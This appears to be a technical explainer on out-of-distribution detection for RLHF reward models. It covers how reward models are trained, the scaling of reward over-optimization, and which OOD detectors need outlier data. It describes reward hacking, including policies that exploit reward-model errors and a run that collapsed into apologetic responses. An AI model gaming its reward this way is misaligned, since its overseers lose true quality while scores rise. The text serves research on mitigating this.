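# Out-of-distribution detection for reward models: the need for outlier data and the alternatives

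## What is a reward model, and when is a response outside its training data?

A reward model is a program, usually an adapted language model, that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, meant to predict how much people would prefer that response. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for turning a language model trained on raw text into a useful assistant. People compare a limited number of responses, the reward model generalizes from their choices, and its scores replace human judgment on the far more numerous responses that nobody has time to read. The scores are most dependable on responses similar to the ones people compared. On other responses they can be badly wrong, and developers can't tell from the score alone when this happens.

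Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection aims to recognize inputs unlike a model's training data. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) write that current detection techniques need additional information about the outliers and do not apply to reward prediction for language models. They propose using next-token probabilities instead. Whether they are right depends partly on what "unlike the training data" means for a reward model, which depends on how people build and use one.

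### From comparisons to a score

Reward models are trained on preference data, which consists of prompts with two responses each, one of which an annotator has marked as better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of conversations between 1,500 people and 21 language models. Someone asked who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source because political positions change. The annotator preferred the Ramaphosa answer, but the record doesn't include the reason. That answer was correct, but it was also longer and more cautious, and a reward model trained on many such choices can learn to reward any of these properties.

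To build the reward model, developers usually take a pretrained language model, remove the layer that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), and put in its place a small layer that outputs a single number. Write R(x, y) for the number it gives to response y on prompt x, y_w for the preferred response and y_l for the other one. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons, turns two scores into a probability:

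P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(R(x, y_w) − R(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The training loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of that probability, −log σ(R(x, y_w) − R(x, y_l)), and training lowers its average over the dataset.

Suppose the model gives the Ramaphosa answer 2.0 and the Zuma answer 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the probability of the observed choice is σ(1.5), or about 0.82, and the loss is about 0.20. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be about 0.18 and the loss about 1.70. The size of the loss gradient with respect to the score difference is one minus the probability of the observed choice, so a pair that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin hardly changes the model.

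The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 100 to both doesn't change the loss, so a reward of 7 has no meaning by itself, and no fixed threshold marks a score as suspiciously high. The loss also has no term for responses outside the dataset. The model still scores them, but the score depends on how the network happens to extrapolate.

### Why optimization leads away from the data

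Developers use the reward model's score in reinforcement learning or in best-of-N selection. In reinforcement learning, the language model being trained, called the policy, generates responses. The reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more probable. Developers usually apply a KL penalty, a deduction that grows as the policy's token probabilities move away from those of a reference model. Best-of-N selection draws N responses to the same prompt and keeps the highest-scoring one, without changing the policy.

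Either way, the procedure searches for high scores, and a high score can come from a good response or from an overestimate. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a language model produces three possible outputs with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward mixes acceptability with a spurious feature. It ranks the two common outputs correctly but gives the highest reward to the rare output, which is the worst of the three.

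With these numbers, best-of-N selects the rare output whenever it appears among the N samples, which happens with probability 1 − 0.98^N. With one sample, average acceptability is 0.74. With four, it rises to 0.84, because selection mostly picks the good output over the middling one. With a hundred, the rare output appears 87% of the time and the average drops to 0.47. Only about 4% of randomly drawn pairs would contain the rare output, so annotators would have had little chance to correct the mistake.

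Reinforcement learning has the same effect, but it works by changing the probabilities of outputs. Under the KL-penalized objective, the ideal policy multiplies each output's original probability by a factor proportional to e^(r/λ), where r is the output's reward and λ is the weight of the penalty. If the penalty is weak enough, even a very rare output can become more likely than a common one because its reward is slightly higher. Liu and colleagues note that the optimized policy may favor responses that were rare or absent in the preference data, and that a reward model's accuracy on the old distribution doesn't guarantee accuracy on the new one.

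### Over-optimization

Over-optimization, or reward hacking, occurs when the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality falls. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a case in which a reward model had come to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy produced more and more of these responses, and the training run collapsed.

Measuring the effect properly requires many judgments of true quality, and human judgments are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a large "gold" reward model in place of human annotators, a design that most later work has copied. Their gold model, with 6 billion parameters, labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels. They then optimized against a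 proxy and checked each stage with the gold model.

As optimization increased, the gold score rose, peaked and fell under both reinforcement learning and best-of-N. Gao and colleagues measured optimization by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimized and initial policies. The divergence measures how far the response probabilities have moved. For best-of-N it equals log N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 6 for a thousand samples and 10 for sixty thousand. The gold score followed d(α − βd), where α and β are constants fitted to each proxy. The score therefore peaks at d = α/2β, and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. They chose the formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then held up to N = 60,000. For reinforcement learning the fitted curve was d(α − β log d), which falls more slowly at large d. Larger proxies and more comparisons both raised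 the gold scores and reduced the decline after the peak.

Gao and colleagues expect that quality falls, rather than levelling off, mostly because responses leave the proxy's training distribution. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy will keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Independent, well-behaved noise can't explain the fall, because if the proxy equals the gold score plus such noise, the expected gold score still rises with the proxy score, only more slowly, as optimization partly selects for lucky noise. The experiments did not sort responses into familiar and unfamiliar ones, so attributing the fall to unfamiliar responses is an interpretation of the curves, but it is the main reason to think OOD detection might help.

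The problem persisted four years later with better models. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and best-of-N up to 8,192. For each proxy they recorded the highest gold score that any N reached. That peak grew in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies √(log M) by only 1.4, so more preference data helps, but by less and less. A straight line in M fits badly (an R² of 0.57 against 0.99 for the smallest proxy). Plain log M fits that proxy almost as well as √(log M), so the slow growth is more certain than the exact formula.

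Aouad and colleagues tested neither human preferences nor actual policy training. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) provide a close parallel for training in *Rubric Dropout*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter policy on medical questions against a weak language-model judge, then graded it on a separate benchmark with both that judge and a stronger one. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the weaker judge's score climbed to 72%. The weaker judge used written criteria and was not a reward model fitted to comparisons, so the result applies to such reward models only by analogy.

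Not every imperfect reward model produces this curve. If its scores are all off by the same constant, it still ranks every response correctly, and best-of-N does no harm (*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, 2026). The damage comes when the errors differ between responses and the model most overrates the ones the search selects.

### In-distribution for which model?

A response is in-distribution for a reward model if it resembles the responses in the preference data used to train the model, and out-of-distribution if it does not. Responses that annotators rejected count as much as those they preferred, so a rude, wrong answer is in-distribution if annotators compared many like it.

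A response is outside a reward model's training data when it is unlike the comparisons used to train the reward model, even if the underlying language model saw similar text in pretraining. For example, if the comparisons cover only English coding questions, the scoring layer has not been fitted to poems. Its score for a Portuguese sonnet is then an extrapolation, even if the language model was pretrained on a large amount of Portuguese poetry. A high probability under the policy doesn't show that a response is within the training data either, because an over-optimized policy gives high probability to responses that the reward model overrates.

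A prompt–response pair can be unfamiliar because of its prompt or its response. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model Induced by Direct Preference Optimization*, use "prompt shift" for prompts that come from a new distribution and "response shift" for responses that come from a new source while the prompts stay the same. To test prompt shift, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles. To test response shift, they kept the prompts of UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and had a different language model answer them. Reward models lose accuracy under both shifts. Over-optimization mainly involves response shift, because it can happen even when the set of prompts doesn't change.

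Shifts also differ in size. New responses to the training prompts from a comparable model are a small shift. Lin and colleagues also studied a larger shift by training on one dataset and testing on quite different ones, which changes both the prompts and the responses. A single reinforcement learning run can cover the whole range, since early responses look much like the training data and later ones may be unlike anything annotators compared. A detector that catches pages of gibberish may still miss an answer that is only longer and more apologetic than usual.

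### Scoring the detector

Since the difference is one of degree, a detector usually computes an OOD score for each input and compares it with a threshold. Take a higher score to mean more outlier-like, so that the detector rejects inputs above the threshold and accepts the rest. (Many papers use the reverse direction, which changes nothing of substance.)

The most common measure of a detector is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen outlier gets a more outlier-like score than a randomly chosen in-distribution input, with ties counting half. A value of 50% is chance and 100% is perfect, as *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) explains. Suppose three in-distribution responses score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8, and three outliers score 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. There are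 nine pairs, and each gets a 1 if the outlier scores higher:

| | In-distribution, 0.1 | In-distribution, 0.2 | In-distribution, 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier, 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Outlier, 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Outlier, 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Seven of nine pairs come out right, so the AUROC is 78%. No threshold enters the calculation.

FPR@95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, does fix a threshold. It is the error rate on one class when the threshold correctly classifies 95% of the other, but papers differ on which class is positive. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) and *In or Out?* (2023) treat in-distribution inputs as positive, so their FPR@95 is the share of outliers the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs. *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift* (2021) treats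 outliers as positive, so its FPR@95 is the share of in-distribution inputs the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of outliers. The example above has only three scores per class, so reaching 95% requires classifying all three correctly. Under the first convention, accepting all three in-distribution responses puts the threshold just over 0.8, and the detector misses two of the three outliers, giving an FPR@95 of 67%. Under the second, catching all three outliers puts the threshold just under 0.5, and the detector wrongly flags one of the three in-distribution responses, so the same scores give an FPR@95 of 33%.

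The two conventions also need different data. Setting a threshold that accepts 95% of normal inputs requires only normal inputs, but setting one that catches 95% of outliers requires examples of outliers. Calculating AUROC or either version of FPR@95 requires examples of both classes, so even a detector built without outlier data needs some for evaluation.

Neither measure accounts for how common outliers are. Suppose a detector catches 95% of outliers and wrongly flags 5% of normal responses, which would be a very good result. If 1% of responses are outliers, then out of a thousand responses it correctly flags about 10 and wrongly flags about 50.

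### The likelihood of a text

Some OOD scores start from the probability that a language model gives to a text. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token given the tokens before it. The likelihood of a response is the product of these probabilities along its length:

p(y | x) = p(y_1 | x) × p(y_2 | x, y_1) × … × p(y_T | x, y_1, …, y_(T−1))

If a three-token response has next-token probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, its likelihood is their product, 0.18. Each further token multiplies the likelihood by a number no greater than one, so long texts have tiny likelihoods even when each word is quite predictable. A hundred tokens with a probability of 0.8 each have a likelihood of about 2 in 10 billion. Researchers therefore usually work with the logarithm of the likelihood, which turns the product into a sum, and often divide it by the number of tokens to compare texts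 of different lengths.

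## Which standard detectors need examples of outliers?

Dai and colleagues write that current OOD detection techniques "require additional information for the OOD part". In support, they cite a 2018 paper by Eric Nalisnick and others, which shows that generative models sometimes give outliers higher likelihoods than familiar inputs. But the failure of one type of score doesn't show that detectors in general need outlier data.

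Whether the claim is true depends on whether a detector uses outliers for training, tuning or testing. Training on outliers changes the network's weights. Tuning leaves the weights alone and chooses values for a few settings that best separate the outliers from normal inputs. Testing measures how many outliers the finished detector catches. Every detector needs outliers for testing, so the claim only distinguishes between techniques if it is about training or tuning.

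Published classifications don't always separate detectors by whether they need outliers. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) distinguishes methods that compute a score, change training, or expose the network to outliers. It discusses ODIN and Mahalanobis under scoring, next to scores that need no outliers, although both detectors were originally tuned on outliers.

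### Scores that need no outliers

Most research on OOD detection concerns classifiers, usually of images. For each class k, a classifier computes a number f_k(x), called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

p_k(x) = e^(f_k(x)) / Σ_j e^(f_j(x))

The simplest detector treats the largest of these probabilities as a measure of familiarity, so its OOD score is −max_k p_k(x). *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* proposed this score, the maximum softmax probability, as a baseline. It needs only a trained classifier and has no settings to tune, but it is easy to fool. *Generalized ODIN* (Hsu, Shen and colleagues, 2020) quotes an earlier finding that a classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise a class probability of 91%.

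The energy score, from *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020), uses the same logits but doesn't normalize them:

E(x) = −log Σ_k e^(f_k(x))

Familiar inputs tend to have lower energy. Suppose a classifier with three classes gives a familiar image the logits 10, 4 and 3, and an unfamiliar image the logits 3, −3 and −4. The unfamiliar image's logits are each 7 lower, but the gaps between them are the same. Softmax depends only on the gaps, so the largest probability is 1 / (1 + e^(−6) + e^(−7)), or about 0.997, for both images. The energies are about −10.0 and −3.0, so any threshold between them separates the images.

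The two scores are closely related, because log max_k p_k(x) = max_k f_k(x) + E(x). A familiar input tends to have a high top logit and a low energy, which partly cancel in this sum. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* gives an example of two images whose largest probabilities were 1.0 and 0.99 but whose energies were −11.19 and −7.11. A weakness of energy is that some classes get larger logits than others on ordinary data, whatever the input. *TriScore* (2026) corrects for this by subtracting each class's average logit, estimated from in-distribution data, before computing the energy.

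Other detectors ignore the class probabilities and work with features, the activations of an internal layer, written z(x) here. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, model the features of each class as a Gaussian cloud with its own mean μ_c and a covariance matrix Σ that all classes share. They estimate both from the training data. The OOD score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest cloud:

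M(x) = min_c (z(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z(x) − μ_c)

The inverse covariance gives more weight to distance in directions where the training data vary little. If two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, an input 2 units from the mean along the first feature scores 1, and an input 2 units from the mean along the second scores 16.

Lee and colleagues tested this basic score on a ResNet (a standard image network) trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The task was to detect photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset. The score reached an AUROC of 93.9%, compared with 89.9% for maximum softmax probability. With the threshold set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images, it caught 54.5% of the house numbers, while maximum softmax probability caught 32.5%. The score may not need class labels. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*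 (2020) found that a single cloud fitted to all the training data works about as well as one cloud per class.

Nearest-neighbor distance drops the Gaussian assumption. The detector stores the features of the training examples, and the OOD score of a new input is the distance to the k-th closest of them, z_(k):

D_k(x) = ‖z(x) − z_(k)‖

A large k makes the score less sensitive to a single odd training example. A developer can choose k without outliers, but choosing it by its success on outliers means tuning on them. Similarity to the nearest training example can also be one part of a larger score, as in an image detector by Tack and colleagues. In *Exposing Outlier Exposure*, Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2022) count this detector among the best of its type.

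### Detectors tuned on outliers

ODIN, the detector from *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, starts from maximum softmax probability and adds two adjustments. The first divides every logit by a temperature T before the softmax:

S(x; T) = max_k e^(f_k(x)/T) / Σ_j e^(f_j(x)/T)

At T = 1, the score depends mostly on the classes whose logits are closest to the top one, since a class with a much lower logit adds almost nothing to the sum. At a very large T, the score ranks inputs by the average gap between the top logit and all the others. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that the exact value of T hardly matters once it is large, and that temperature generally helps more than the other adjustment.

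That other adjustment changes the input slightly in the direction that raises the score:

x̃ = x + ε sign(∇_x log S(x; T))

Here ε is the size of the change to each pixel. The score tends to rise more for in-distribution images than for outliers, which widens the gap between their scores.

The ODIN paper chose T and ε using 1,000 images held out from each outlier dataset in its tests. It tried ten temperatures from 1 to 1,000 and 21 values of ε from 0 to 0.004, and kept the combination that let through the fewest outliers while accepting 95% of in-distribution images. It then tested on the rest of the same dataset, so each detector had been tuned on the kind of outlier it was tested on. With a DenseNet (another standard image network) trained on CIFAR-10, ODIN reduced the share of cropped TinyImageNet photographs that got through from 34.7% to 4.3%.

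An appendix reports how the results changed when the tuning outliers differed from the test outliers. With the same DenseNet, the detector missed 4.3% of the cropped photographs whether it was tuned on them or on pure random noise. Tuning on crops from LSUN, a set of scene photographs, raised the miss rate on resized TinyImageNet photographs from 7.5% to 14.9%. So random noise, which is easy to generate, was a better tuning set here than some real photographs. This result may be particular to CIFAR-10. When the DenseNet was trained on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the best temperature was 1,000 for all five sets of natural photographs but 1 for both types of noise, so a developer tuning on noise would have picked the wrong value.

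The published Mahalanobis detector needs outliers for a similar reason. Lee and colleagues found that earlier layers of a network often separate outliers better than the last one, so they computed the distance M_ℓ(x) at several layers and added the results with weights:

M_total(x) = Σ_ℓ α_ℓ M_ℓ(x)

They fitted the weights α_ℓ by logistic regression on a validation set with 1,000 images from each pair of in-distribution and outlier datasets. They also used ODIN's input change and tuned its size on the same images. In the test with CIFAR-10 and house numbers, the two additions raised AUROC from 93.9% to 99.1% and the share of outliers caught from 54.5% to 96.4%. The basic score needs no outliers and beats maximum softmax probability, but not ODIN tuned on house numbers, which caught 86.6%.

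Since real outliers may be unavailable, Lee and colleagues also tuned on adversarial examples, which are images like the training data, slightly altered to fool the classifier. They write that the detector maintains its performance when tuned this way, but their results support this for only some pairs of datasets. With a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the detector still caught 98.1% of LSUN photographs, compared with 98.9% after tuning on real outliers. With one trained on CIFAR-100, the share of house numbers it caught fell from 91.9% to 41.9%. ODIN's performance fell more, and on that last pair it caught only 12.2%, compared with 20.3% for plain maximum softmax probability.

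Hsu and colleagues designed Generalized ODIN so that tuning needs no outliers. They try six values of ε, the size of the change made to each input, and keep the one that gives held-out in-distribution images the highest total score. They argue that if the change mainly raises the scores of in-distribution images, an ε that raises those scores a lot should also separate these images from outliers.

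In place of a tuned temperature, they have the network learn a divisor for each input. Their starting point is that a classifier's probabilities assume the input belongs to one of the known classes. If d_in stands for "the input is in-distribution", the probability the classifier reports for class y is

p(y | d_in, x) = p(y, d_in | x) / p(d_in | x)

Suppose an unfamiliar image has only a 0.1 probability of being in-distribution and a 0.09 probability of being both in-distribution and a cat. The classifier outputs 0.09 / 0.1 = 0.9 for "cat", which is high confidence for an unfamiliar image. Hsu and colleagues build this division into the network by computing each logit as f_k(x) = h_k(x) / g(x), where g(x) comes from a small extra layer and lies between 0 and 1. Ordinary classification training fits both h_k and g. After training, the detector uses either max_k h_k(x) or g(x) to measure how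 familiar an input is.

Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that h and g are not guaranteed to take on their intended meanings. Without labels for "in" and "out", they note, there is no principled way to learn the two quantities separately, so the method relies on the network's structure instead. They report that the method clearly improves on ODIN and comes close to detectors tuned on outliers, sometimes surpassing them. For comparison, they also ran the older detectors without outlier tuning, fixing T at 1,000 and weighting all layers equally. The value 1,000 came from the original ODIN experiments, so it reflects some knowledge of outliers even when the developer using it has none.

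### Training on outliers

Some detectors do need outliers to exist at all. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, train a network on its normal task and on a large auxiliary set of outliers at the same time. The quantity to minimize is

E_in[L(f(x), y)] + λ E_aux[L_OE(f(x′))]

where L is the usual loss on a training example x with label y, L_OE is a loss on an auxiliary outlier x′, and λ sets how much the outliers count. (For some tasks, L_OE also compares the outlier with a normal example.) The auxiliary set doesn't overlap with the outliers in the test. The idea is that a network trained to treat Wikipedia sentences as foreign will also treat restaurant reviews as foreign.

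For a classifier with K classes, L_OE is the cross-entropy between a uniform distribution and the network's output:

L_OE(f(x′)) = −(1/K) Σ_k log p_k(x′)

This loss is lowest when the classifier gives every class the same probability. With two classes, an output of 0.99 and 0.01 on an outlier gives a loss of about 2.31, while an output of 0.5 and 0.5 gives 0.69. After training, the detector still uses maximum softmax probability, but the network has learned to spread probability more evenly across classes on unfamiliar inputs.

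Hendrycks and colleagues tested this on text as well as images. They trained classifiers on newsgroup posts sorted by topic (20 Newsgroups), questions sorted by type (TREC) and film reviews labeled positive or negative (SST), with Wikipedia sentences as the auxiliary outliers. The test outliers came from ten other sources, including restaurant reviews, emails and image captions. They also trained language models on the Penn Treebank, a standard text corpus, and scored each passage by its negative log-likelihood per word or per character. In the table, false alarms are normal texts that the detector flags when it catches 90% of outliers.

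| Normal text | AUROC without exposure | AUROC with exposure | False alarms without | False alarms with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 82.7% | 97.7% | 42.4% | 4.9% |
| TREC questions | 82.1% | 99.3% | 43.5% | 0.8% |
| SST film reviews | 61.6% | 89.3% | 74.9% | 27.3% |
| Penn Treebank, by word | 81.2% | 99.2% | 48.5% | 1.0% |
| Penn Treebank, by character | 77.5% | 86.3% | 99.0% | 89.4% |

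The improvement is large in four of the five rows. In the fifth, the detector has to flag 89% of normal text to catch 90% of outliers, which makes it useless despite an AUROC of 86.3%. The classifiers were also small recurrent networks, so the size of the gains may not carry over to today's pretrained language models.

The choice of auxiliary data matters a good deal. When the outliers were normal images with random noise added, the classifier learned to recognize only that noise. Images from a generative network helped much less than real ones. Variety mattered more than quantity. When Hendrycks and colleagues used CIFAR-10 as the normal data and classes from CIFAR-100 as outliers, the area under the precision–recall curve, a measure that accounts for the rarity of outliers, was 78.5% with ten classes, 85.1% with thirty and 85.3% with fifty. The exact source of text mattered little. For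 the film-review classifier, books from Project Gutenberg worked slightly better than Wikipedia (90.1% AUROC versus 89.3%). Making the auxiliary text look more like the normal text helped significantly, because otherwise the network can tell them apart by some trivial cue and learns nothing useful.

Outlier exposure hardly helped when the test outliers closely resembled the normal data. It raised AUROC from 61.5% to 63.1% for a classifier of 365 scene types tested on 69 other scene types, and from 75.4% to 75.7% for a CIFAR-100 classifier tested on CIFAR-10. This is the more worrying case for reward models, because responses early in over-optimization differ only slightly from the ones annotators compared.

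Later work found that the auxiliary set can be small. In *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection*, Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2021) treated one class of ImageNet photographs as normal and 29 others as outliers, and trained an ordinary two-class classifier to separate the normal class from random photographs of other things. With 64 random photographs, the classifier beat the best earlier method, which used tens of thousands and had an AUROC of 85.7%. With the full auxiliary set, it reached 97.7%. Blurring the auxiliary photographs quickly reduced the advantage, and Ruff and colleagues suspect that each sharp photograph contains many useful examples at different scales, from overall shapes to textures. They didn't test text.

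Liznerski and colleagues found two limits to this result. Classifiers needed more outliers when the normal data combined many classes, and using random photographs as outliers did little to help them detect subtle defects in manufactured parts. Both limits probably apply to reward models, because preference data cover many topics and styles, and over-optimized responses can differ from those data in subtle ways.

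The energy score also has a version trained on outliers. Developers fine-tune the classifier so that energy falls below one margin on normal data and rises above another on auxiliary outliers. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves that, with ideal training, the resulting energy is a rescaled version of the probability that an input came from the normal data rather than the auxiliary set. A plain two-class classifier would learn the same probability. "Energy-based detection" can therefore mean a method that uses no outliers or one that depends entirely on them to learn the boundary.

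### Choosing a threshold and measuring misses

A developer can set a threshold using only in-distribution data. For example, they can score 1,000 held-out normal inputs, sort the scores from least to most outlier-like, and set the threshold at the 950th score, which is the 95th percentile. About 5% of future normal inputs will then cause false alarms, as long as they resemble the held-out ones.

This procedure does not measure how many outliers get through, and the share can vary widely. In the ODIN experiments, maximum softmax probability with a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 let through 1.6% of uniform noise images and 45.6% of resized TinyImageNet photographs, both at the 95% setting. The same type of network trained on CIFAR-100 let through 98.2% of the noise, and none of these rates could have been predicted from the normal images.

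### Where the claim holds

| Detector | What makes the OOD score high | Outliers used to build it |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | No class has a high probability | None |
| Energy | The logits are low overall | None |
| Mahalanobis, one layer | Features lie far from every class mean | None |
| Nearest neighbor | Features lie far from stored training examples | None, if k is fixed in advance |
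| Generalized ODIN | The learned familiarity value is low | None |
| ODIN, as published | The adjusted top probability is low | Tuning T and ε |
| Mahalanobis, several layers | The weighted sum of distances is high | Tuning layer weights and ε |
| Energy, fine-tuned | The logits are low overall | Training |
| Outlier Exposure | No class has a high probability | Training, and tuning λ |

The claim by Dai and colleagues is right about the last four rows but wrong about the first five. Even ODIN and the layered Mahalanobis detector need outlier examples only because of how their inventors chose the settings, and Hsu and colleagues showed other ways to choose them.

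The evidence is mixed on whether detectors need outliers to work well. Outlier Exposure improved nearly every detector that Hendrycks and colleagues tried, and tuning on outliers raised the Mahalanobis detector's performance from moderate to excellent. However, these results don't give a fair ranking. ODIN and the layered Mahalanobis detector had access to samples of the outliers used in the test, while Outlier Exposure did not, so Hendrycks and colleagues decline to compare the methods' numbers directly. Energy and maximum softmax probability need no outliers, and *TriScore* describes energy as the stronger of the two in many large-scale settings, though for image classifiers rather than reward models.

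Pretraining also makes it harder to say what counts as additional information. Liznerski and colleagues detected unusual images with CLIP, a model pretrained on 400 million pairs of images and captions, by checking whether an image matched "a photo of" the normal class better than "a photo of something". They used no further training images, normal or unusual, and set a new record on two standard benchmarks. But they warn that the pretraining data may have included the kinds of objects that served as outliers in the test. Dai and colleagues' method relies on a pretrained language model, so it too may draw on text far outside the preference data, even though nobody has labeled that text as outliers.

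## What must a detector assume when it has seen no outliers?

Even a detector built without outliers depends on an assumption about what outliers look like. This assumption is easiest to see in an ideal case, where the developer knows exactly how common each input is among normal data and among outliers.

### The ideal detector

Write p_in(x) for the probability of input x among in-distribution data and p_out(x) for its probability among outliers. (For continuous inputs such as images, these are probability densities.) The detector should accept a fixed share of normal inputs, say 95%, and let through as few outliers as possible. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson solved this kind of problem in 1933. Their result, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, implies that the best detector accepts x when

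p_in(x) / p_out(x) > t

where the threshold t determines how many normal inputs get through.

To prove this, let A be the set of inputs that this detector accepts, and let B be any other set with the same share of normal data. The inputs only in A then have the same total normal probability, m, as the inputs only in B. Every input in A has a ratio above t, so the inputs only in A have less than m/t of the outlier probability. Every input outside A has a ratio of at most t, so the inputs only in B have at least m/t. Replacing A with B therefore can't let fewer outliers through.

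Here is an invented example with four kinds of response:

| Kind of response | p_in | p_out | p_in / p_out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 0.50 | 0.10 | 5 |
| Long answer | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| Code | 0.20 | 0.02 | 10 |
| Gibberish | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0 |

Suppose the detector must accept at least 70% of normal responses. If it ranks responses by the ratio, it accepts code and short answers and lets through 12% of outliers. Ranking by p_in alone makes it accept long answers instead of code, and it then lets through 70% of outliers.

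A developer without outlier data doesn't know p_out. The simplest response is to ignore it and reject inputs whose p_in is low, as Christopher Bishop proposed in 1994. This gives the same ranking as the ideal detector if p_out is the same for every input, because dividing by a constant doesn't change the order. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) points out that Bishop interpreted the method as a ratio with a uniform distribution in the denominator.

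A uniform p_out is a strange assumption for text. If all sequences of 100 tokens were equally likely, almost every outlier would be gibberish. Over-optimized responses are often fluent, so a detector based on this assumption targets the wrong kind of outlier.

### When outliers get higher likelihoods

*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) showed that p_in can fail badly when used alone. Three types of image model trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles all gave higher likelihoods to SVHN house numbers than to their own training photographs. The first, Glow, converts an image into simple random noise through reversible steps, which lets it compute an exact density. The second, PixelCNN, predicts each pixel from the previous ones, much as a language model predicts tokens. The third, a variational autoencoder, compresses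 an image into a short code and reconstructs it.

Nalisnick and colleagues measured likelihood in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of values in the image, so a lower number means a higher likelihood. A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.46 on held-out CIFAR-10 photographs and 2.39 on house numbers. Each image has 3,072 values, so the gap is about 3,300 bits, or a factor of 2^3300 in density. A Glow model trained on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing, also gave higher likelihoods to handwritten digits (1.83 versus 2.96). Averaging the likelihoods of five Glow models didn't help, and neither would stopping training early, since the gap was there throughout. However, a Glow model trained on house numbers did not give higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10.

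Their explanation is that house numbers "sit inside" the CIFAR-10 distribution, with roughly the same average pixel values but less variation. A one-dimensional example shows how less variation can make data look more likely. Under a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the expected log density of data with mean 0 and variance v is −0.92 − v/2. This is −1.42 for data from the distribution itself and −1.04 for data with a variance of 0.25, so the narrower data look more likely on average. These small gains can add up over the thousands of values in an image.

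Nalisnick and colleagues derived a similar result for a restricted version of Glow, using a rough approximation around the mean. Images of house numbers had lower variance than CIFAR-10 photographs in all three color channels, so the formula predicts a higher likelihood for them whatever the model's parameters. When they made images grayer, which reduces variance, the likelihoods rose as predicted. Images of a single flat color had the highest likelihood, at 0.59 bits per dimension.

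The ratio correctly marks the house numbers as outliers when p_out is a model trained on house numbers, but training that model requires outlier data. A Glow model trained on house numbers encodes held-out house numbers at 2.06 bits per dimension, compared with 2.39 for the model trained on CIFAR-10, so the average log ratio is about −1,000 bits per image.

Dai and colleagues cite Nalisnick and colleagues' paper in support of their claim. The paper mentions exposure to outliers as one remedy, but it mainly warns against relying on likelihoods. That warning is also relevant to Dai and colleagues' method, which fits the next-token distribution of the reward model's training data "without introducing additional OOD response information" and treats low probabilities as a sign of unfamiliarity. The method uses each token's probability separately rather than the likelihood of the whole response,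 so the failure on images may not carry over in the same form.

### Typical inputs and likely inputs

A second explanation for the house numbers is that the most likely input can be a very unusual one. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, with a log-likelihood of 100 × ln 0.9, or about −10.5. A particular sequence with 90 heads and 10 tails has a log-likelihood of about −32.5, which makes it about 3.5 billion times less likely. But there are about 17 trillion such sequences, so the coin gives exactly 10 tails about 13% of the time. It gives all heads only about once in 38,000 tries, so 100 heads in a row would be a good reason to suspect a different coin.

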